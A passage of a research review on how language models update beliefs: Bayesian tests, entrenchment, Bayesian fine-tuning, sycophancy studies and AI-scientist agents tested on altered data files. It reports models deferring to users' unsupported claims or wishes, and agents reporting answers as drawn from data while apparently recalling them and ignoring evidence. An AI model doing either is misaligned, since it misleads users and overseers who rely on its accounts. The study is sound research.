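This argument is good for any single forecast but weaker for a large set, because a model that always jumps to 100 per cent will sometimes be badly wrong, and standard scoring rules penalise that heavily. But even a large set of outcomes would not show which particular updates were too big.

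Yuan and colleagues treat the human forecasts as a proxy for rational updating, not as the truth. The website's users have a good forecasting record, but they had seen more than the one headline and summary that each model received. A model that updated less than they did may therefore have responded correctly to the evidence it was given.

The models' confidence moved in the same direction as the human forecasters' in only 22 to 35 per cent of cases, counting "no real change" as a direction. Yuan and colleagues describe the models as mostly too cautious. The scale probably contributed, because the models stated their confidence from 1 to 10 and so could not report a small revision. However, a measure based on token probabilities gave similar results. When asked only whether the news should push the forecast up, down or neither way, one model agreed with the human forecasters in nearly 49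 per cent of cases, up from 34. It could often tell which way the evidence pointed without adjusting its confidence suitably. Showing the models all the earlier news as well did not help, and made the two larger reasoning models worse.

Larger forecasting systems do much better. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* describes one that keeps a probability and a written summary of the evidence, and has a language model revise both at each step of its research. On 400 questions from ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting, the system outperformed the best public methods. It also averages several runs and applies a statistical correction to the result, so its success does not show that each revision was the right size.

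### Changes of mind that someone could predict

Some tests need neither an exact posterior nor human forecasters. Before the witness speaks, there is a probability of 0.26 that she will say "red": 0.9 × 0.2 for the case where the wall is red, plus 0.1 × 0.8 for the case where it is not. If she says it, the probability of a red wall goes up to 0.69. If she says the wall is not red, it goes down to 0.03. The average of these, weighted by how likely each is, is the number the reasoner started with:

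0.26 × 0.69 + 0.74 × 0.03 ≈ 0.2

Whatever the evidence, a reasoner who expects to be more confident tomorrow should be more confident already. Its confidence over time should form what mathematicians call a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value equals its current value. If someone can predict the direction of the reasoner's next update from its present view alone, something other than the evidence is driving the update.

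He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the property into a test. They had six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, reason about future events, contested opinions from an online debating forum and decisions on conference papers. Another model read the reasoning and estimated how confident it was at each stage. He and colleagues then fitted a straight line:

change in belief = *M* × initial belief + constant

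A reasoner with the martingale property should have a slope *M* of zero. A positive slope means high beliefs tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, which He and colleagues call entrenchment. With a slope of 0.1, a belief that starts at 0.9 changes by 0.08 more than one that starts at 0.1.

When the models reasoned step by step, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. It averaged 0.04 for forecasts and 0.10 for contested opinions. Instructions to think critically made almost no difference overall. On the forecasting questions, where the outcomes were known, slopes further from zero were associated with less accurate predictions.

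He et al. tested how a model's beliefs change while it thinks, rather than how they respond to new evidence from outside. Thinking can legitimately change a belief, as it does for Pollock's detective, who has had all the clues for a week, but it should not regularly strengthen a model's belief in whatever it first said. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the same requirement to successive answers, so a model's belief should not shift systematically as it adds its own answers to the context.

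Models can also err in the opposite direction when they receive new data. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five frontier models choose batches of experiments in chemistry and biology, receive the results and choose again. They estimated the models' beliefs about the best option from both the written reasoning and the choices, and the two estimates agreed well.

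They also found a flaw in the original score. If an estimate of the initial belief happens to be too high, the next estimate will probably be lower, so the belief will seem to have fallen even though nothing has changed. Such errors push the slope below zero and make a rational reasoner seem to overreact. Akke and colleagues corrected for this and still found negative slopes at every step, whether the prompt gave the full chemical names or only abstract labels. The models were giving the latest data too much weight. The flaw is unlikely to explain the positive slopes that He and colleagues found, since it lowers slopes.

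A nonzero slope can result from sound updates correcting a mistaken prior. Suppose a model starts with a confidence of 0.9 in each of a set of claims, only half of which are true. Good evidence will greatly lower its confidence in most of the false claims but can only slightly raise its confidence in the true ones, so anyone who knows the model's record can predict that its confidence will fall on average. Mistaken priors may explain part of what Akke and colleagues saw, because the beliefs moved most at the first step, when the models first had data to compare with their general knowledge of chemistry. Passing the test also proves little, since a model that never changes its confidence has a slope of exactly zero.

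### Teaching a model to imitate a Bayesian

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained models to update their beliefs better by having them imitate a program that follows Bayes' rule. In each of five rounds of a flight-booking task, the model recommends one of three flights to a simulated user and then learns which one the user wanted. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user never says how much each of these matters, so the model has to infer it from the user's choices.

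There are 624 possible users, so a program called the Bayesian Assistant can keep track of them all. It first treats every set of preferences as equally likely, then uses Bayes' rule after each choice to shift probability towards the preferences that fit. It recommended the right flight 58 per cent of the time after one round and 81 per cent after five. Most of the untrained language models hardly improved after the first round. Asking them to reason step by step did not help much, and neither did giving them 30 rounds instead of five. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* reports that untrained models often fall back on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest option.

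Qiu and colleagues then trained two versions of each of three small models. One version learned from an "oracle" that always recommended the flight the user wanted, and the other learned from the Bayesian Assistant, including its many mistakes. The table shows the percentage of correct recommendations after five rounds, where guessing would score 33%, and the results on two tasks not used in training.

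| Model and training | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, untrained | 37 | 37 | 54 |
| Gemma 2 9B, oracle | 61 | 53 | 61 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Bayesian | 76 | 66 | 73 |
| Llama 3 8B, untrained | 38 | 41 | 59 |
| Llama 3 8B, oracle | 62 | 56 | 63 |
| Llama 3 8B, Bayesian | 75 | 65 | 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, untrained | 37 | 36 | 43 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, oracle | 53 | 48 | 66 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Bayesian | 68 | 59 | 69 |

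The models learned more from the Bayesian Assistant, which was often wrong, than from an oracle that was always right. A likely reason is that in the early rounds, nothing in the context shows which flight the user wants. The oracle's answer is correct but does not follow from the evidence, whereas the Bayesian Assistant's guess does.

The skill transferred well to hotels, a task with the same structure as flights. Web shopping is a harder test because it uses descriptions of real products, and the range of possible preferences is too large for anyone to write a Bayesian program easily. The trained models improved there too, but models trained directly on shopping did better, and the advantage over oracle training was smaller. Qiu and colleagues also recruited 500 people to act as users. The untrained models did well with them from the start, probably because most people like cheap flights,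 but only the trained models improved as they received more information about each person.

These results leave open whether the trained models update beliefs or have only learned which recommendations a Bayesian would make. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, studied the same models, mainly Gemma, by training simple decoders to read the user's likely preferences from the numbers a model computes while processing the text. The decoders recovered the Bayesian Assistant's beliefs more accurately from the Bayesian-trained model than from the oracle-trained one, and very poorly from the untrained one.

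A decoder may be able to read a belief that plays no part in a model's answer. To test for this, Tsvilodub and colleagues altered the models' internal numbers to insert a different belief, for example that the user strongly prefers low prices, and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and otherwise stayed the same. It did so 77 per cent of the time in the Bayesian-trained model and 52 per cent of the time, which is close to chance, in the oracle-trained model. Random alterations of the same size had almost no effect.

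In another experiment, they used an ordinary formula to calculate the best recommendation from the decoded beliefs. This improved on the Bayesian-trained model's own recommendations by only 2 percentage points, but on the oracle-trained model's by 9. The oracle-trained model had information about the user that it was not using, much like the models in BayesBench that improved when the prompt repeated their own guesses. Only the Bayesian-trained model showed much sign of a connection between its reasons and its conclusions, which an answer alone cannot establish. Even there the connection was partial, and an insertion worked only when it covered many layers and many tokens at once.

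### Whether Bayes' rule is the right standard

Exact Bayesian calculation is impossible for most real questions, as Pollock complained. A reasoner with limited time and memory must take shortcuts, so a departure from Bayes' rule is not necessarily a fault.

The tests use problems small enough to solve exactly. Estimating the bias of the coin takes two additions and a division, and the prompt supplies the totals. On larger problems, a tester can use weaker requirements that a limited reasoner could still meet. Confidence should move in the right direction, and it should not depend on how many messages the evidence arrives in, or on the order of the evidence when that order carries no information. The trained flight-booking models met the requirement about order, since their accuracy did not change significantly when Tsvilodub and colleagues shuffled the earlier rounds.

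A more serious difficulty is that Bayes' rule does not correct wrong priors or likelihoods. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues asked models for their priors, likelihoods and posteriors in separate conversations and measured how well the models' updates correlated with those the rule requires. Larger models were more consistent. But the correlation can be perfect even if every update is twice as large as it should be, and a model can follow the rule consistently while using wrong likelihoods.

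If a model's likelihoods are wrong, following Bayes' rule can make its confidence less accurate. Suppose a model assigns a witness's statement a likelihood ratio of 9 when the true ratio is 2. Exact updating raises its confidence from 0.2 to 0.69, but the correct figure is 0.33. A model that discounts its own estimate and stops at 0.4 departs from the rule but ends up much closer to the correct figure.

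Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, found this pattern in practice. Some ways of having a model take in evidence produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often performed better than exact calculation from the models' own probabilities, which suggests that those probabilities describe the world badly. Similarly, the Bayesian Assistant assumed that people choose consistently with their preferences. When real people did not, the language models that had learned from it made better recommendations.

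A defender of Bayes' rule can answer that discounting one's own estimates is a response to higher-order evidence that they are often wrong, which a full Bayesian calculation would include. This answer preserves the rule as an ideal, but it also means that agreement with a model's own stated likelihoods is a poor measure of good reasoning. The coin, the film ratings and the poker hands are better tests because the tester knows the true likelihoods.

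Even with the right standard, a model's stated probability may differ from its internal belief. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares models' stated beliefs about the hidden state of a game with beliefs decoded from their internal states. The internal beliefs were substantially more accurate, and their updates were also more Bayesian in the early rounds but became less so as play went on. A poor stated probability may therefore come from poor reporting rather than poor updating. The risk is probably smaller for the most capable models, since Smolin and Wilder found that a single stated probability predicted those models' decisions almost as well as a whole set of answers did.

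## Telling evidence from pressure when a user disagrees

A witness who calls a wall red makes a definite report, and a tester can state how reliable the witness is. Users of language models often say something vaguer, such as "I think you are wrong". Suppose a model concludes from a photograph and a note about the lighting that a wall is red, and the user gives that reply. If the user has stood in the room, the reply is testimony about the wall. If the user has only the same photograph and note, the reply adds little information about the wall, but it is higher-order evidence that the model may have made a mistake, because someone else drew a different conclusion from the same material. If the user has bought furniture to match a white wall and hopes for a different answer, the reply may be pressure with no evidential value.

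When a user disagrees, the model usually cannot tell whether it is facing evidence or pressure, and one reply can contain both. Sycophancy is deferring to a user's stated view more than the evidence warrants, so we must decide how much evidence the disagreement provided before we can call a change of answer sycophantic.

### How far disagreement should move a reasoner

Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, contrasts two reasons for losing confidence. A new weather forecast may require someone to be less sure of sun tomorrow without suggesting that they reasoned badly before. Learning that they are exhausted or drugged, or that competent and well-informed people disagree with them, does suggest bad reasoning. Christensen thinks a reasoner should take such evidence seriously, even if doing so violates some ideal of rationality. For example, someone who has correctly proved a theorem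 and then learns that they were drugged should become less sure of it, although an ideal reasoner would be certain of whatever follows logically from what it knows.

In a standard example, two friends each divide a restaurant bill in their heads and get different answers. Suppose each is right nine times in ten, their errors are independent, and they never make the same error. The probability that the first is right and the second wrong is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The reverse is equally likely, and the probability that both are wrong is 0.01. When they learn that they disagree, the first friend's confidence should therefore fall from 0.9 to 0.09 ÷ 0.19, or about 0.47. If the second friend were right only six times in ten, it should fall only to about 0.78. How much the first friend should yield therefore depends on how reliable the second is.

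The calculation uses only the friends' track records. Defenders of yielding insist on this because a person who says "my friend got a different answer, so my friend must have made a mistake" is relying on the disputed reasoning. Christensen's *Disagreement, Drugs, etc* (2016) also frames the issue in terms of reliability. This framing suits machines because a tester can measure a program's reliability without deciding whether the program is rational.

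Lasonen-Aarnio (2013), in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, argues that higher-order defeat leads to a puzzle. A doctor might correctly work out a dose from a patient's chart and then learn that she may have taken a drug that distorts reasoning. The chart still supports the dose, so under one correct rule she should believe that it is right, but under another she should suspend judgement because her thinking may be faulty. A theory that allows for higher-order defeat needs both rules, and here they conflict. Adding a third rule to settle the conflict may not help, because she could also get evidence that she had misapplied that one. Lasonen-Aarnio concludes that higher-order evidence has only a limited power to defeat.

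Conee (2021) replies in *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment* that a theory of higher-order defeat can avoid the dilemma if it explains what justifies withholding judgement. González de Prado, in *Dispossessing Defeat*, denies that the cautious doctor is failing to respond to her reasons. On his view, doubts about her own reasoning, even misleading ones, can make her lose possession of the reasons the chart gave her. This fits Lord's point that having a reason takes more than knowing a fact.

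The dispute matters most when a model has solved a problem correctly and a competent user disagrees. Christensen's view is that the model may be entirely right to lose confidence, while Lasonen-Aarnio's is that, in at least one respect, it should have kept its answer. Neither view supports giving way to a user who has shown no sign of knowing the subject.

### Judging a change by the support at the time

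Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, judge a change of answer by the support available when the model made it, not by whether the new answer was correct, because the model does not have the answer key. A model that follows a carefully edited textbook has updated well, even if the passage turns out to contain a misprint. Adopting the answer of a user who is guessing is a bad update even when the guess is right. Yuan and colleagues had a similar reason for not scoring forecasts against outcomes.

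This standard changes how to interpret a test in which models abandon correct answers. Suppose a question has ten options and a model gives option C a probability of 2 per cent. A source that is right on 90 per cent of such questions says the answer is C. If the source's errors are spread evenly over the wrong options, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ (0.1 ÷ 9) = 81, which raises the probability of C to about 62 per cent. The model ought to switch, even if C is wrong. For a source that is right half the time, the ratio is 9 and the probability rises only to about 16 per cent, so the model should normally keep its answer.

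### One false claim from many sources

Shapira and colleagues tested whether deference to users is special or just one case of in-context updating, in which a model revises its answer because of information in its context. They gave four frontier models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna from OpenAI, and Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 from Anthropic) multiple-choice questions that each model had already answered correctly. They added a sentence to each question that endorsed the wrong option another model had rated most plausible, and changed only who endorsed it.

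In one version, the user wrote "I believe the answer is" followed by the option. In others, the claim came from a friend of the user, a professor, a standard textbook, several independent experts or a lookup tool. The models followed all of these to some extent, but they followed credible sources far more often than the user's belief. In a separate test, the prompt said that an unnamed source was right 20, 50 or 90 per cent of the time, and the models followed the source more often when its stated accuracy was higher. When the user and a credible source endorsed different wrong options in the same prompt, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's option.

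Some of this does not look like careful weighing. Models were especially influenced by an answer from a tool they had called, but most shifted nearly as much when the user merely said the tool had given that answer. They also followed an unsupported claim more often when it was the user's own than when the user attributed it to a friend.

The next experiment separated the user's role as a source from their role as an audience. In one condition, the prompt said that the user would see the answer and could respond. In the other, it said that only an independent grader would see the answer. Both prompts said that the score depended only on factual correctness. The user's false belief shifted the answers by a similar amount in the two conditions.

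A model that ignored the instructions about the audience would produce the same result, so Shapira and colleagues tested whether the models understood those instructions and used them when the audience affected the best choice. They asked the models who would receive the answer, and gave them a side task in which one choice earned points only if the user saw the reply.

### The trade-off between resisting users and accepting corrections

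If deference to users is part of a general readiness to update, a model that defers less may simply update less. To test this, Shapira and colleagues added questions that the models had got wrong, which made up half the set, and had the user or a trustworthy source endorse the correct option. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21 per cent of cases and Sonnet 5 in 78 per cent, so Opus 5 would look much better on a test of sycophancy alone. But Opus 5 also adopted a trustworthy source's suggestion in only 27 per cent of cases, compared with 98 per cent for Sonnet 5.

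The figures of 21 and 78 per cent measure how readily each model changed its answer, not how often it was wrong, because half the suggestions were correct. Opus 5 changed its answer only 6 percentage points more often for a credible source than for an unsupported user, which is a small difference for a reasoner meant to weigh evidence. For Sonnet 5 the difference was 20 points, but it still followed most unsupported suggestions.

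Opus 5 may be justified in discounting a contrary source if it is usually right on questions like these, and it had no information that the testers had drawn half the set from questions it had answered wrongly. Differences in confidence might explain why the two rates rise and fall together across models. Shapira and colleagues therefore also kept the model the same and changed its instructions, telling it not to be swayed by the user. These instructions did not mention other sources, but the model relied less on those too. For the frontier models, the drop in reliance on the user and the drop in reliance on other sources had a correlation of 0.87. The same conflict between updating beliefs and keeping them appeared in Belief-R.

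### Removing the weights that support sycophancy

Two behaviours can vary together without sharing a cause inside a model. To look for a shared cause, Shapira and colleagues set 1,000 parameters, or weights, to zero in each of two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. That is about one in ten million of the weights they could have chosen.

They selected the weights with a simple estimate. Let ℓ be the loss on a response, a number that goes up as the response becomes less probable. Setting a weight *w* to zero changes the loss by roughly:

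change in loss ≈ −*w* × ∂ℓ/∂*w*

They averaged this over 512 examples of a model giving way to a user, and looked for weights whose removal should make those responses less likely. Before choosing the final 1,000 weights, they excluded those that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions. None of the examples involved a professor, a textbook or any other outside source.

The table shows how often each model gave way to a user on new questions, and how far an assertion moved it. Movement is the change in the log odds (natural log) of the asserted answer.

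| Measure | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave way to the user (%) | 57.4 | 37.5 | 51.3 | 29.4 |
| Movement towards a user's wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Movement towards a reliable source's correct answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

A correct statement from a reliable source multiplied Llama's odds on that answer by about 460 before the change and about 17 afterwards. This shift towards correct answers shrank proportionally more than the shift towards users' errors in Llama, but proportionally less in Qwen.

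General damage is an unlikely explanation. The models' scores on reading, knowledge and programming tests changed little, and removing 1,000 random weights of similar size had almost no effect on sycophancy. The altered models could still learn the meanings of arbitrary labels from examples in the prompt, so they were using their context.

Shapira and colleagues then repeated the selection using only examples of models following reliable sources. About a third of the 1,000 weights were the same as before. When the original selection was repeated with new examples of sycophancy, 70 to 85 per cent were the same, so the two behaviours depend on some of the same weights but probably not all. Nobody has done the same experiment on the frontier models in this study, whose weights are not public.

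### What a learned bid for approval explains

The usual account traces sycophancy to training. People who rate answers tend to prefer those that agree with them, so training on their ratings rewards agreement, and the model learns to seek approval. Shapira and colleagues accept that training can have this effect but think the account puts too much weight on the user.

The results on sources favour the updating account. Seeking the user's approval would not obviously explain why a model gives a textbook more weight than the user, or why it responds to a stranger's record of accuracy. The audience experiment is weaker evidence, because a model could keep a habit of agreement that no longer depends on an audience, just as a person who learned politeness through praise may stay polite when nobody is watching. The experiment counts against the idea that the model is calculating how to please the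 reader, but not against the idea that approval originally produced the habit.

Some findings in the same study fit the approval account better. Shapira and colleagues tried prompts in which the user expressed only a wish, such as "I'd be pleased if you said" a certain option. Such a wish is hardly evidence about a factual question, but it changed Llama's answers 57.7 per cent of the time, about as often as a stated belief or doubt did. It changed Qwen's answers 73.6 per cent of the time, considerably more often than those did. The models may have read some of these wishes as instructions, but following an instruction is not responding to evidence either.

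Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, found signs of both processes in a much larger set of conversations. They asked eight models a question and then had a user push a particular answer three times. With reasoning switched off, the models adopted false answers to basic factual questions only 1.3 per cent of the time. For logic puzzles, the rate depended on how many clues a model had to combine to refute the user. It was 6.4 per cent when one was enough and 48 per cent when 12 or 16 were needed.

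Yang and colleagues also found that models gave way in 3.5 per cent of conversations about hard puzzles they could reliably solve and 35.5 per cent of conversations about those they could not. Most of the yielding therefore came from models that had no good answer of their own. Following a confident person can be reasonable in that position, although it would usually be better for the model to admit that it cannot solve the puzzle. When Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna ran at maximum reasoning effort, neither adopted any wrong answers on the reasoning problems.

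These low rates are compatible with the 78 per cent for Sonnet 5 because the tests differed. Shapira and colleagues used harder questions, chose half of them because the model had got them wrong, and told it to reply with only the letter of an option. This left the model no room to check a claim, so it had little to go on except who made it.

On questions about personal choices, by contrast, the models ended up endorsing the user's preferred choice in 77 per cent of conversations, and greater reasoning effort barely changed GPT-5.6 Luna's rate. These questions give the model no fact to verify, and a tendency to please the user is a natural explanation. Yang and colleagues compare the two patterns to a distinction in social psychology between conforming because others may know better and conforming to be accepted.

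The two accounts can both be true, because one concerns how a behaviour arose and the other how it now works. Training that rewards agreement could have taught models to give users' assertions too much weight within the same process they use to weigh information from textbooks and tools. That would explain why models give a user's claim more weight than a claim from the user's friend, but not more than a professor's. It would also explain why blunt attempts to reduce sycophancy make models less likely to update when they should. It would not explain why models' answers are also affected when a user only expresses a wish and asserts nothing.

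### Varying evidence and pressure separately

In most real conversations, evidence and pressure arrive together. *BeliefScope* (Guo and Cui, 2026) separates them with a two-by-two design. In one case, the claim is that a patient with a respiratory illness should receive antibiotics. The symptoms fit either a viral or a bacterial infection. The evidence is a new laboratory culture showing a harmful bacterium, along with signs of infection in part of the lung. The pressure is a message from the clinic director, who says antibiotics should be prescribed today and expects a prescription before the holiday closure.

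Each has a matching control. In place of the laboratory result, the model may read that the file contains a provisional decision to prescribe, with no new finding. In place of the director's demand, it may read that the director wants to know the final decision. This gives four combinations:

- neither evidence nor pressure
- evidence alone
- pressure alone
- both together

Guo and Cui measure the effect of evidence by adding it once with the pressure present and once without, then averaging the two changes in the answer. They calculate the effect of pressure the same way. A positive number means the answer moved in the direction the evidence or pressure favoured.

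They wrote 36 such cases, half favouring the claim and half opposing it, and asked for three forms of answer: a probability from 0 to 100, a choice (support, oppose or uncertain), and a recommended action on a five-point scale. For choices and actions, the effect is the share of comparisons in which the answer moved the expected way minus the share in which it moved the other way, so it runs from −1 to 1.

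| Model and form of answer | Effect of evidence | Effect of pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, probability | 5.6 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, choice | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-8B, action | −0.04 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, probability | 0.6 | −8.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choice | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, action | 0.07 | −0.02 |

Both models responded more to evidence than to pressure when choosing whether to support the claim, but Qwen's recommended actions responded more to pressure than to evidence. This resembles a failure of reactivity, although the effect of evidence on action was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Llama's stated probabilities moved against the pressure. Their average response to evidence was close to zero because they moved in the expected direction in some cases and in the opposite direction in others.

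The design only works if the pressure contains no evidence, which is hard to arrange, as the antibiotics case shows. A clinic director may well know something about antibiotics, so a model could reasonably treat the director's view as testimony. The provisional decision in the control might also suggest that a clinician had already found grounds for treatment. If so, part of what Guo and Cui count as pressure is evidence, and their measure of the response to evidence leaves out some of that response.

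Guo and Cui warn that a model's profile depends on how one measures it. In a separate comparison, they replaced the neutral message from the director with one asking the panel to follow the case materials. Qwen's apparent response to pressure on the action scale fell from 0.26 to −0.04, because the new control encouraged attention to the evidence. Even with the neutral message, evidence affected Qwen's actions more than pressure did in this comparison, the reverse of the result in the table. Different settings for generating the answers probably account for the reversal. Much of Qwen's apparent advantage over Llama in responding to evidence also disappeared once both models used the same settings.

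Telling a model to resist pressure could also give misleading results. On 12 of the cases, telling a third model, Gemma3-12B, to resist pressure lowered the net effect of pressure on its probabilities by 9 points but increased their total movement under pressure by nearly 7 points. The model had started to move away from what the director wanted, so the director was still influencing its answer. Gemma responded more strongly to evidence under pressure when the instruction also told it to update on new facts.

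### When asking for confidence changes the answer

A tester might ask a model to state its confidence throughout a conversation, to see whether a belief weakens before the model abandons it. Psychologists have found that people who repeatedly express an attitude tend to hold it more firmly. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (ACL 2026), Huang, Kwak and An tested whether the same is true of six language models.

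Huang and colleagues asked the models yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, medicine and hate speech. They then showed the models up to four rounds of messages, written by GPT-4o, that argued for the wrong answer. After each round, they asked the original question again in a separate prompt, which they kept out of the conversation. They ran the whole procedure both with and without asking the models to rate their confidence from 0 to 5.

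Asking the models to state their confidence made them easier to persuade in 12 of 18 combinations of model and subject. GPT-4o-mini's resistance to persuasion fell by an average of 18.7 percentage points. On hate speech, Qwen 2.5-7B kept its answer 61 per cent of the time under ordinary persuasion and 5 per cent when it also had to state its confidence. Two small models mostly became harder to persuade. Mistral 7B's resistance on general knowledge rose from 9 to 45 per cent. The study included no frontier models, so it is unclear whether they would show either effect.

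Huang and colleagues suggest that stating confidence may expose uncertainty that would otherwise stay hidden, or that the extra task may make it harder for a model to keep its answer. Either way, tests that track a model's stated confidence may partly cause the changes they record.

The persuasion in this study also went beyond pressure without evidence. Some messages contained arguments or invented statistics, and a model that accepted them may have been too trusting rather than too eager to please. Huang and colleagues then trained the models to resist persuasion, which raised GPT-4o-mini's resistance to 98.6 per cent while preserving most of its knowledge. But a model that ignored every user would score just as well on both measures. We could say that the trained model had learned to tell evidence from pressure only if it also accepted good corrections.

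### Writing down the reasons before the complaint

Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, tested for both kinds of error. Bui gave five of Google's Gemini models a piece of code to review, then a complaint that identified no fault. The models' confidence that the code met a requirement fell about as much when the code did meet it as when it did not. Bui regards this as a failure to distinguish sound work from faulty work.

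Given the evidence the models had at the time, an equal loss of confidence in both cases is not obviously a mistake. The complaint was the same in each case, and the models did not know which requirements the code met. If users complain more often about bad work, a complaint is some evidence of a fault even when the code is correct. But a model would be wrong to let a vague complaint outweigh a check it had already carried out.

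To fix this, Bui has the model list its main claims, the checks behind them and its confidence in each before it reads the user's reply. Bui also tells the model to keep work it has checked if the complaint is vague, and to investigate if the complaint is specific. In the code reviews, the models reversed 12.2 per cent of their correct judgements without this remedy and 0.02 per cent with it.

A smaller test used finished reports and calculations, and included both valid corrections and mistaken complaints. Without the list, the models spoiled 55 per cent of the sound drafts after a mistaken complaint. With it, they spoiled 12 per cent and still fixed 23 of 25 flawed drafts, compared with 24 without it. When they wrote the list only after reading the complaint, they spoiled 45 per cent. Bui tried simply instructing models to be stubborn on a set of difficult academic questions, which protected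 correct answers but made the models reject valid hints too.

The list works best when it records real checks. When the models had no tools for a question, their notes on evidence were often just phrases like "checked manually", and the notes slightly lowered accuracy. Writing a list too early could also lead smaller models to commit to unfinished code and defend it before they had tested it.

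## AI scientists given altered data

The tests so far gave models evidence as sentences in a prompt, but an AI scientist has to find the evidence itself. It is an agent, a language model that works in a loop. The model writes code, a computer runs the code on the data, and the output goes into the model's context before the next step. Testers usually give the agent a question and a dataset, then compare its final answer with a fixed key. They take a correct answer as a sign that the agent worked it out from the data, but the agent may have known it already.

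Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, altered data files to see whether AI scientists' answers would change. Most of their questions came from BAISBench, a biology benchmark. Luo, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking AI scientists for omics data–driven biological discovery*, built it by having GPT-4o turn the findings of 41 published studies into 193 multiple-choice questions. Each question comes with the study's measurements of how active each gene was in thousands of individual cells. Zhang and Li found 22 questions that a single calculation on the data file could decide. They dropped four because the calculation did not support the answer in the key, and used the other 18.

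### One gene in three altered files

One question asks which gene "was used to identify endothelial cells", which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The options are PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7. The answer key lists PECAM1, a well-known marker of these cells. For example, *Multi-omics analysis of human tendon adhesion*, a separate study, identifies endothelial cells partly by their high PECAM1 activity.

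To find the answer that the data support, Zhang and Li took each of the four genes and subtracted its average activity in all other cells from its average activity in endothelial cells. The gene with the largest difference is the supported answer, and in the original file that is PECAM1. They then made three altered versions:

- **Evidence intact.** They shuffled the order of the cells and genes and renamed the donors. The supported answer is still PECAM1.
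- **Evidence withdrawn.** They deleted PECAM1 from the file, so the calculation no longer gives a result for it.
- **Evidence reversed.** They swapped the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell. PAX7 now has the endothelial pattern, so it is the supported answer.

Zhang and Li specified each calculation in advance and repeated it on every altered file to check that the edit had worked. They also had to remove traces of the edits. During development, one agent discovered a swap from an old file name inside a compressed file, and some files contained summaries of the original measurements. They therefore rewrote every file, including the originals, in the same way.

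Six agents answered the question in 16 runs, each starting afresh. All 16 chose PECAM1 when the evidence was intact, but they differed on the other versions:

| Runs | PECAM1 deleted | PECAM1 and PAX7 swapped | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (3) | PECAM1, but said the data could not decide | PAX7 | derived |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (2) | PECAM1 | PAX7 | eliminated |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (1), Claude Opus 5.5 (3), Claude Sonnet 5 (3), GPT-5.6 Sol (3), Biomni (1) | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | recalled |

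After the deletion, Opus 5.5 wrote that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list" and then chose PECAM1 as "the only option left". Zhang and Li call this noticing without acting. It looks like receptivity without reactivity, and like the split Sadhu and colleagues described between labelling a defeater and revising the answer. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports a different failure, never taking the evidence into account, in 68 per cent of agents' recorded runs.

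### Evidence-grounded accuracy

Zhang and Li's main measure, evidence-grounded accuracy, gives credit for an answer only if the agent does three things:

- It answers correctly on the original data.
- After the withdrawal, it changes its answer or says that the data cannot decide.
- After the reversal, it switches to the answer that the data now support.

All 16 runs on the PECAM1 question were correct on the original file, but only Haiku's three also met the other conditions, so the agents' evidence-grounded accuracy was 3/16 (19 per cent). The version with intact evidence is a control for how often answers change when nothing relevant has changed.

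The measure also sorts correct answers by how the agent responds to the two edits. A derived answer meets both conditions, while a recalled answer meets neither, as expected if it came from memory. An eliminated answer stays the same after the withdrawal but follows the reversal. Deleting PECAM1 removes the evidence for that gene but not the evidence against the other three, so an agent can still reach the answer by ruling them out. Zhang and Li classify patterns of behaviour and do not claim to have observed the reasoning behind them.

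Denying credit for elimination seems harsh, because if exactly one of four options is right and the file contains evidence against three of them, choosing the fourth is a sound inference from the data. But an AI scientist could also eliminate those three from memory, since the genes are well-known markers of other kinds of cell, and the measure does not distinguish the two cases.

### Why one run is not enough

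Zhang and Li prove that nobody can establish from a single run that an answer depended on the data. Two agents can produce the same full record on the original file, including the code, the outputs and the answer, even if only one of them would change its answer when someone reverses the data. An evaluator who has only that record must give both agents the same score, although only one follows the evidence.

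The proof requires only that two such agents be possible, much like the old point that a table of stored answers could pass any fixed series of tests. Records can still be useful, since an agent's remark that it answered from memory is good evidence that it did, though not proof. The result does not apply to someone who can inspect how the agent works, as anyone could with OSCAR. It does limit Zhang and Li's own method, because two agents could respond alike to every version the method uses and differently to another. Because each altered file needs a new run, the method describes how an agent tends to treat a question, not what produced a particular answer.

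### What the agents did

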